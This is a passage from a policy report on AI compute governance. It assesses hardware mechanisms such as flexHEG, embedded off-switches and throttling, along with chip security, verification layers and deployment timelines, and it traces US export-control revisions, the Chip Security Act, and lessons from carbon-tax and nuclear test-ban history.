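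The guarantee processor must have access to enough of the chip's work to count it correctly. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour placing it in the path of the chip's data, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Inspectors would then not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think developers could ordinarily bear an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

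### Thousands of small switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the control into the AI chip itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each do a simple but essential task, such as routing data, and would stop without a valid licence.

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops until it receives another licence. As in attestation, the random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

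The chip therefore switches off by default, which matters because nobody can send a stop signal to a chip that a smuggler has hidden and disconnected from the internet. A location check would show only that such a chip had stopped responding. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key can also defeat a location check, but the blocks in Petrie's main design store no secret keys.

Anyone trying to unlock a chip would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls that budget tight once designers add protections against physical attack. Even blocks ten times larger would use about 5 per cent of the transistors.

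An off-switch limits how much a chip computes but doesn't control what the chip is used for. A licensed owner could train a forbidden model until the allowance ran out, so the authority would need other evidence to decide whether to renew the licence. Thieves might also target the authority's signing key, since anyone who stole it could unlock every chip. If every copy of the key were lost, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and keeping backups in different places.

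Enforcement could also be gentler than a complete shutdown. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of an Nvidia A100 with circuits that restrict its shared cache, a store of fast memory. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed a model's reading of prompts by up to 80 per cent but barely affected how fast it wrote answers. Slowing the cache's responses mainly slowed the writing instead. An authority could therefore slow one kind of work while it investigated. The circuits would be cheap to add, but the researchers tested them only in simulation and assumed that attackers can't alter the chip's hardware, which a state might try to do.

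### How secure are today's chips?

Chips already have some security features, and the case for new hardware depends partly on how well those features work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls their record "mixed at best". Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past the protections of leading companies. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and its rival AMD use to protect software and data on their processors.

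Much of this evidence concerns other processors, but it is also relevant to AI chips. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's central processor. Like CNAS, it warns that commercial protections aren't built to stop physical attacks.

Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to try to break their products. Companies also have a commercial reason to accept weaker security, because stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release. Security has improved in some other devices. In the early 2010s, people commonly used publicly known methods to break the protections on up-to-date iPhones, but this is no longer possible.

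Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They say existing features may prove secure enough, but they expect most on-chip checks to have flaws that a determined state could exploit.

### Verification that doesn't rely on the chip

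Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance with a treaty if fully developed. Only one relies on the security of the AI chip.

| Layer | What it uses | Relies on the AI chip's security? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of the chip's work | Yes | Flaws may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | No | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
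| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, with samples of declared work run again on trusted computers | No | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No | Staff may be loyal to the violator |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | No | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | No | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

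Baker and colleagues classify flexHEG as a kind of network tap, because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. Taps and sensors also need to be secure, but their designers don't have to trade security for computing speed, and technicians can fit some versions to existing chips.

Sensors may be too imprecise to rule out a violation. If inspectors could account for a cluster's computing only to within 5 per cent, the owner of 100,000 H100s might hide the work of 5,000 of them. On the assumptions used earlier for cloud audits, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, which is above the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

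The three layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If a secret project needed 50 people and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With ten carefully chosen people, it would be 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that this kind of verification will weaken if AI systems take over much of the work.

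### How ready are the stronger controls?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some receive more than one rating because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Software-based location checks, chip registries |
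| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

Many of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including metering, proof of training and off-switches, are among the least mature. Physical inspections are ready and have a long history in arms control, but inspectors can't monitor every chip continuously. These maturity ratings come from published research, so they could miss progress that a chip company has kept secret. Where sources disagreed, the ratings follow the more cautious view.

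In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using tamper-proof limits on computing as a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. They concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready to deploy.

Estimates of the time needed run to several years. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and that widespread deployment would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also gives 18 months to four years for developing hardware that can resist tampering by a well-resourced state, though the two estimates may share a source.

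Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total with a different method. They allow one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

Attaching devices to existing chips could be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance* still rated flexHEG as needing research and development. The delay may be due more to a lack of investment than to technical difficulty. But all these estimates come from outside the companies that would have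 to build the hardware, and Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules.

### How quickly would new chips take over?

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power multiplies by *g* each year, every new chip has the stronger control, and nobody retires an old one. After *t* years the stock is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times its original size, while the part without the control hasn't changed. The share with the control is therefore 1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

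| Yearly growth (*g*) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In a separate analysis, it found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If that rate held, the total stock would eventually grow about 2.5 times a year too. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. It is therefore reasonable to assume, cautiously, that the stock will double each year.

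These percentages are shares of computing power, not of the number of chips. If owners of 100 H100s add 80 equipped B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they triple their computing power. The B200s then provide 67 per cent of the computing power but make up only 44 per cent of the chips.

Starting later greatly increases the number of unequipped chips, but it doesn't change the percentages, which count from the first equipped chip. The current stock is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s. If the stock doubles every year, there would be about 57 million unequipped H100-equivalents after an 18-month delay and 320 million after four years.

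How much those chips matter depends on the control's purpose. A government trying to keep a rival behind the frontier cares mainly about the old chips' share of the total, which shrinks quickly. Old chips are a harder problem for a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed size, because they can perform as many operations as before, however many new chips exist.

### Old chips and chips outside the scheme

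Retiring old chips would help only a little. If owners scrapped a tenth of the remaining old chips each year while the total stock still doubled, coverage after three years would rise from 88 to 91 per cent. Owners may also sell old chips instead of scrapping them, possibly to people who want chips without controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which favours hardware controls over restrictions on releasing models, acknowledges that older hardware complicates the transition.

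Retrofitting could make a much bigger difference. If technicians fitted devices to 80 per cent of the old chips at the start, coverage would reach 90 per cent a year later, assuming the total number of chips doubled and every new one had a device. But the chips they missed would probably include most of the smuggled ones. Petrie and Aarne also warn that retrofitted devices may be easier for owners to separate from the chips, so the devices might need their own sealed enclosures. Precise monitoring could require millions of sensors, one for every chip, but Baker and colleagues suggest that one per server rack might be enough if inspectors accept larger errors.

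A firmware update would be the fastest option. It could make existing chips require regular licences, but it would depend on the security features those chips already have. Someone holding a smuggled chip could also decline to install it.

Inspectors could monitor many of the remaining old chips in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the host countries agreed, inspectors could therefore reach a large part of the stock by visiting relatively few sites.

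Some new chips would also lack the control because their makers hadn't joined the scheme. A rule covering only Nvidia would miss Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a quarter of Broadcom's and Nvidia's combined output, if Nvidia's expected sales for the year are spread evenly. If a quarter of new computing power stayed outside the scheme, coverage would reach only 66 per cent after three years in which total computing power doubled annually, and it could never exceed 75 per cent.

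American law could bring Google and Broadcom into the scheme, but not Huawei. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so leaving it out would barely change worldwide coverage. Leaving it out would matter much more in a treaty with China, where domestic designs supply about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. China would have to equip those chips itself and let other countries verify this.

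### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Researchers disagree about how well the hardware must resist tampering by a state. *Hardware-Level Governance* would require only that tampering leave evidence. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG's enclosures to resist even highly motivated states, though they admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Evidence of tampering can be enough when inspectors have regular access. Suppose a country secretly opens the enclosures of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. If inspectors examine 60 chips chosen at random and can always recognise tampering, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000. The country would risk exposing its violation to gain only 5 per cent of the cluster.

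That threat doesn't deter a government that is leaving the treaty. It could open every enclosure in public, and inspectors would learn nothing new from the broken seals. The control's value then depends on how fast the government can unlock the chips. At 20 a day, unlocking 100,000 would take almost 14 years, but at 2,000 a day it would take 50 days. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish between proving what chips have done and guaranteeing what they will do. Evidence of tampering is enough for proof, but a guarantee requires an enclosure that makes the chip useless before anyone can bypass the control.

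Export controls face a similar problem even without a treaty. American inspectors can't see a broken seal on a smuggled chip if they can't enter the Chinese data centre that holds it. An off-switch for such chips must keep them from working, possibly even when a state has years to study them. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats withstanding a state as a more ambitious test.

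The lower standard therefore suits a treaty whose members accept inspections and want to keep it in force. Hardware meant to restrain a government that refuses inspections has to meet the higher standard, for which the industry doesn't yet have a suitable benchmark. *AI Security Priorities* notes that existing tamper-resistance standards, such as the American FIPS 140-3, weren't written with attacks by states explicitly in mind.

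## Do interim controls lead to stronger ones or take their place?

American chip controls have become much broader since 2022 but not much harder to evade, and the government has both tightened and loosened them. The Chip Security Act would add regular reviews of stronger mechanisms, but it would let the Commerce Department keep the weak ones indefinitely. Experience with nuclear test bans suggests that a partial measure can last for decades unless something forces governments to improve it.

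### Four years of revisions

| Date | Change | Direction | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter | Limit China's military modernisation |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, more countries, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tighter | Close loopholes |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with caps on chips for dozens of countries | Tighter, but never enforced | Keep advanced AI from hostile users while sharing its benefits |
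| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | Looser | Spare American companies a burden and avoid offending other countries |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China | Looser | Support American jobs and leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Tighter | Stop evasion through rented computing |

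The 2023 revision is the best example of gradual improvement. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections and almost the same computing speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS replaced that test a year later with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. BIS also extended license requirements to 43 countries to make smuggling through third countries harder. It could fix the loophole because it had seen how companies used it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the press expected updates at least once a year.

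The diffusion rule was a much bigger step. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. The United States and its closest partners would have almost unlimited access to chips, dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have national caps, and countries under an American arms embargo would have none. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel explained that Chinese companies were renting chips from foreign clouds and that ByteDance was behind much of Malaysia's data-centre boom.

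BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It did not restrict the renting that Patel had described until November 2026, 22 months after the rule appeared. By then Chinese companies had reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for years ahead. The diffusion rule might not have prevented this, since it limited the total number of chips in each country more directly than it limited who could rent them, but its withdrawal left the problem without a remedy.

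The withdrawal also created doubt about whether an older rule still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States. BIS settled the matter only on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the requirement predated the diffusion rule and remained in force (BIS, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to buy Blackwells and other high-end chips without licences.

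The January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export chips of this kind to China, but kept it for Chinese-owned companies in most other countries. A company in Shanghai could therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 than its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) compares the November rule to the one it formally replaced, though the new rule is much narrower. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as wanting to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". The rule has no national caps, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. But it can apply to chips already in a data centre. According to The National Law Review, the owner of a foreign data centre needs BIS's authorisation if it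 later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company.

Over these four years, BIS tightened its rules to cover more chips, countries and customers, and learned from evasion. But none of the rules required exported chips in general to report their location, let alone to stop working without a licence. Most enforcement still depends on documents and customer checks, which are among the easiest controls to evade. The lack of such requirements is only weak evidence that the early controls displaced stronger ones, because nobody had a way to disable unlicensed chips ready to install in 2022.

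(Several of these measures were "interim final rules". The term means that a rule takes effect while the agency collects comments, not that the agency plans to replace it.)

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closer to an interim measure in this report's sense, because it includes a process for adding stronger mechanisms. The most recent detailed text is an amendment to the House defence bill from June 2026, by the Republican sponsor Bill Huizenga. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets these deadlines:

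| Time after the Act becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The Commerce Department recommends security mechanisms to Congress |
| 270 days | It proposes regulations |
| One year | It issues a final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then yearly for three more years | It assesses possible enhancements |
| Up to two years after an assessment | It may require the enhancements |

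If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the first mechanisms would be compulsory by January 2028. The department would finish its first assessment of stronger ones by January 2029 and could require them by January 2031. New chips would then take several more years to make up most of the world's computing power.

Audits or written assurances would still satisfy the first requirement without a location check. The June text usefully limits those assurances by requiring an American company that gives one to certify that it or its subsidiaries continuously control the chips, including their repair and disposal. But the department could also accept assurances from other organisations it considers reliable.

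The bill was originally more demanding. The 2025 Senate version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, required location verification within 180 days and a study of additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing. By August 2025, a House version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) had extended the deadline to a year. By March 2026, audits and legal attestations could substitute for location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The June text no longer names workload verification among the subjects the department must study.

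The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The concessions may have helped win that support, but there was no vote on the stricter version to compare it with.

Supporters and critics disagree about what the later reviews could lead to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the original study could result in workload checks or a kill switch, and that the security mechanisms could introduce weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the protection, because the clause it cites means only that the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new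 hardware. The clause doesn't clearly prohibit either, although a company could cite it in court if the department tried to require one.

The department would have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale, but it would not have to act on the results. It could also waive the Act's requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers hadn't dealt with competition from uncontrolled foreign chips. For a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

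The timetable also makes it easy to relax export rules too soon. The report due after 210 days must include any recommendations for more flexible exports of chips with security mechanisms, but those mechanisms don't have to be in use until the end of the first year. The department could therefore recommend larger exports before it had any evidence of how many diversions the mechanisms missed.

### Is it law yet?

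As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, carried a report in July that senators were adding it to their defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which deal with chip sales and chipmaking equipment. The defence bill that the House had passed had no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final bill. Eastland reports that the measures had changed little and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

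The final wording could still differ from Huizenga's June text. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that exporters could still choose between the two. The administration had discussed the three bills with Congress but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. A year earlier, negotiators had left the Gain AI Act out of the final defence bill, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* (2025) reports.

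Representative Foster, the Act's Democratic co-sponsor, already plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He had this idea before the current Act existed. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2025 that he wanted chips to report their location and refuse to start without a proper export licence.

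Both sides of the argument can cite Foster's plan. Supporters of gradual improvement can say that he is taking the easier step first and returning for the harder one, while critics can say that the harder step has already been delayed more than 18 months and now needs a second bill. Democrats will control the House from January, which should help Foster get a hearing, but he would still need the Senate's agreement and normally the president's signature.

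### How a weak control can delay a strong one

A weak control can delay a stronger one by making the problem seem less urgent. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggested that this could ease some lawmakers' concerns, but congressional leaders cleared the chip bills three days after the announcement. However, Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal, and a voluntary measure might have satisfied Congress without it.

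Companies also invest in meeting existing rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits, and when the government restricted it in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to defend the existing threshold. The same could happen with security mechanisms, where a cloud company that had built a large auditing department might argue that audits were enough, especially if a stronger rule would force it to replace its chips.

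The existing system can also use up the available money and staff. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require ten more employees at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, about the price of 480 H100s at $25,000 each. That money would pay for writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. The June text requires the Commerce Department to support research where necessary, but sets aside no money for it.

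The delay that would cancel out an interim control's benefit can be estimated. Suppose the interim control stops a share *s* of diversion, and a stronger control would stop a share *S* and arrive in *T* years without the interim one. If diversion is steady, the interim control does more good than harm as long as it delays the stronger one by less than *sT*/(*S* − *s*) years. The table assumes that the stronger control stops 90 per cent of diversion and would otherwise take six years. Its last column assumes that diversion, rather than staying steady, doubles every year along with the world's stock of computing power.

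| Diversion stopped by the interim control | Break-even delay if diversion is steady | Break-even delay if diversion doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 2 months |
| 30% | 3 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 14 months |

Delaying the stronger control does much more harm when diversion is growing, because more chips are diverted in the seventh year than in the previous six combined. This calculation counts chips equally whenever they are diverted, but a government that particularly valued slowing a rival in the next few years would accept a longer delay. If the interim control speeds up adoption of the stronger one, there is no trade-off.

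Interim controls might lead to stronger ones by giving BIS information it currently lacks. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. An authority that issues operating licences would need much the same record. The department could also require companies to report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering, so that engineers could design against real attacks. The IAEA's stronger inspections after Iraq likewise built on an existing staff and legal system.

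### Experiments with a carbon tax

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, tested whether offering people an easy policy makes them less willing to support an effective one, a tax on carbon emissions. The easy policy was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

The researchers ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, and found that introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax. They suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. Telling participants how little the nudge would achieve, and making the tax seem less costly, removed the effect without reducing support for the nudge.

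This is good evidence that a weak policy can weaken support for a strong one, but the situation with chip controls differs in three ways. A government could introduce a carbon tax quickly, whereas a chip off-switch still has to be developed, so an interim chip control would apply while the stronger option isn't available. Most of the direct cost of a chip control also falls on a few companies rather than every household. And the experiments measured people's choices when they first saw the policies, while Congress would return to chip controls over several years and could learn from their failures.

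Studies of real climate policy are more encouraging. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) argues from the experience of Germany and California that early policies can make stricter ones easier to adopt, for example by lowering the cost of clean technology. The equivalent for chips would be a location check that led manufacturers to better secure their keys, which a licensing system could then use.

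An interim control might be worth adopting even if it makes a stronger one less likely. Suppose a stronger control would stop 90 per cent of diversion and has a 50 per cent chance of being adopted. An interim control that stops 30 per cent is still worthwhile in the long run unless it reduces that chance below 25 per cent. A weaker interim control can do harm even if it reduces the chance only slightly. One that stops 10 per cent is harmful if the chance falls below about 44 per cent.

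The finding about disclosure is probably the one that applies best to compute controls. If the Commerce Department told Congress that a check missed half of all diversion, lawmakers would have less reason to think the problem was solved, and the carbon-tax experiments suggest that they wouldn't necessarily abandon the check.

### The partial test ban

The history of nuclear test bans shows how long a partial measure can last. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, partly by their radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year,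 and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

They never closed that gap, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty sensibly matched the rule to the available checks, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. The preamble committed the three countries to seek an end to all tests.

A comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. Fallout had been the main reason for public alarm about testing, so moving the tests underground removed much of the pressure to stop them. The partial treaty also strengthened the case for continuing, because President Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests to win the support of American military leaders, and the weapons laboratories built their work around those tests. The nuclear powers carried out more than a thousand further tests, most of them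 underground.

The 1963 treaty did include a way to strengthen it. A third of its members could call a conference to consider amendments, and in January 1991 the members held one on extending the ban to underground tests. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original members, including the United States, which opposed this one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several haven't. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

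The history of nuclear test bans offers supporters of interim measures some encouragement, because long technical preparation made a stronger agreement easier to verify. From 1976, an international group of scientists designed a seismic monitoring network and ran three large trials of it before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was finished. Much of the treaty's monitoring system now operates, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty still isn't in force, though, so technical preparation wasn't enough to secure a stronger agreement.

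It is unclear whether the partial treaty delayed the comprehensive one. Without it, the two sides might have compromised on five inspections a year, or they might have kept testing in the atmosphere. The Senate might also have rejected a complete ban in 1963.

### Designing a control that improves

The test-ban treaty and the Chip Security Act both allow for improvement, but if nobody acts, the weaker control continues. Legislators can change that default in several ways.

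They could put an expiry date on the weakest methods of compliance. For example, the Act could accept written assurances only until January 2030, unless independent tests showed that the assurances caught most diversion. The date should apply to the method, not the whole control. The time limit in the AI Overwatch Act is less helpful because it applies to the control itself, which Eastland describes as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. If Congress did nothing when that ban ended, controls could become looser rather than stronger.

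Scheduled reviews help if they force a decision. The Act could make the Commerce Department either require each feasible improvement by a deadline or explain publicly why it refused. Each review should include the measured miss rate and the known methods of evasion. Reviews under the June text would cover effectiveness and the cost of tampering, but independent testers wouldn't have to try to smuggle chips past the mechanism. Reviews should also continue for longer. The last one under the June text would be due five years after enactment, which may be too early to assess hardware that takes four years to develop.

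Research on stronger controls needs its own budget, because an agency with a backlog of licences will usually deal with the backlog first. Congress could pay for prototypes of tamper-resistant enclosures and for independent laboratories to try to break into them. Officials would then have tested designs ready to adopt when a scandal or a major diversion created the political will.

Triggers written into the rules in advance could tighten them without waiting for such an event. For instance, if testers defeated a location check in more than a third of their attempts, the department would have to require an additional check within a year. Another trigger could depend on when a stronger control is ready. Once a licence-locked chip had survived a specified set of attacks, new export models would have to include the technology two years later.

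Triggers can also go wrong. An agency that wanted to avoid tightening might choose easy tests, and a chip company might delay a prototype so that it never qualified as ready. A trigger might also force companies to install a mechanism with a flaw the tests had missed. Independent laboratories could run the tests, and the department could be allowed to postpone a requirement for six months if it published its reasons. Congress would have to approve any longer delay, so officials could no longer keep a failing control in place by doing nothing.
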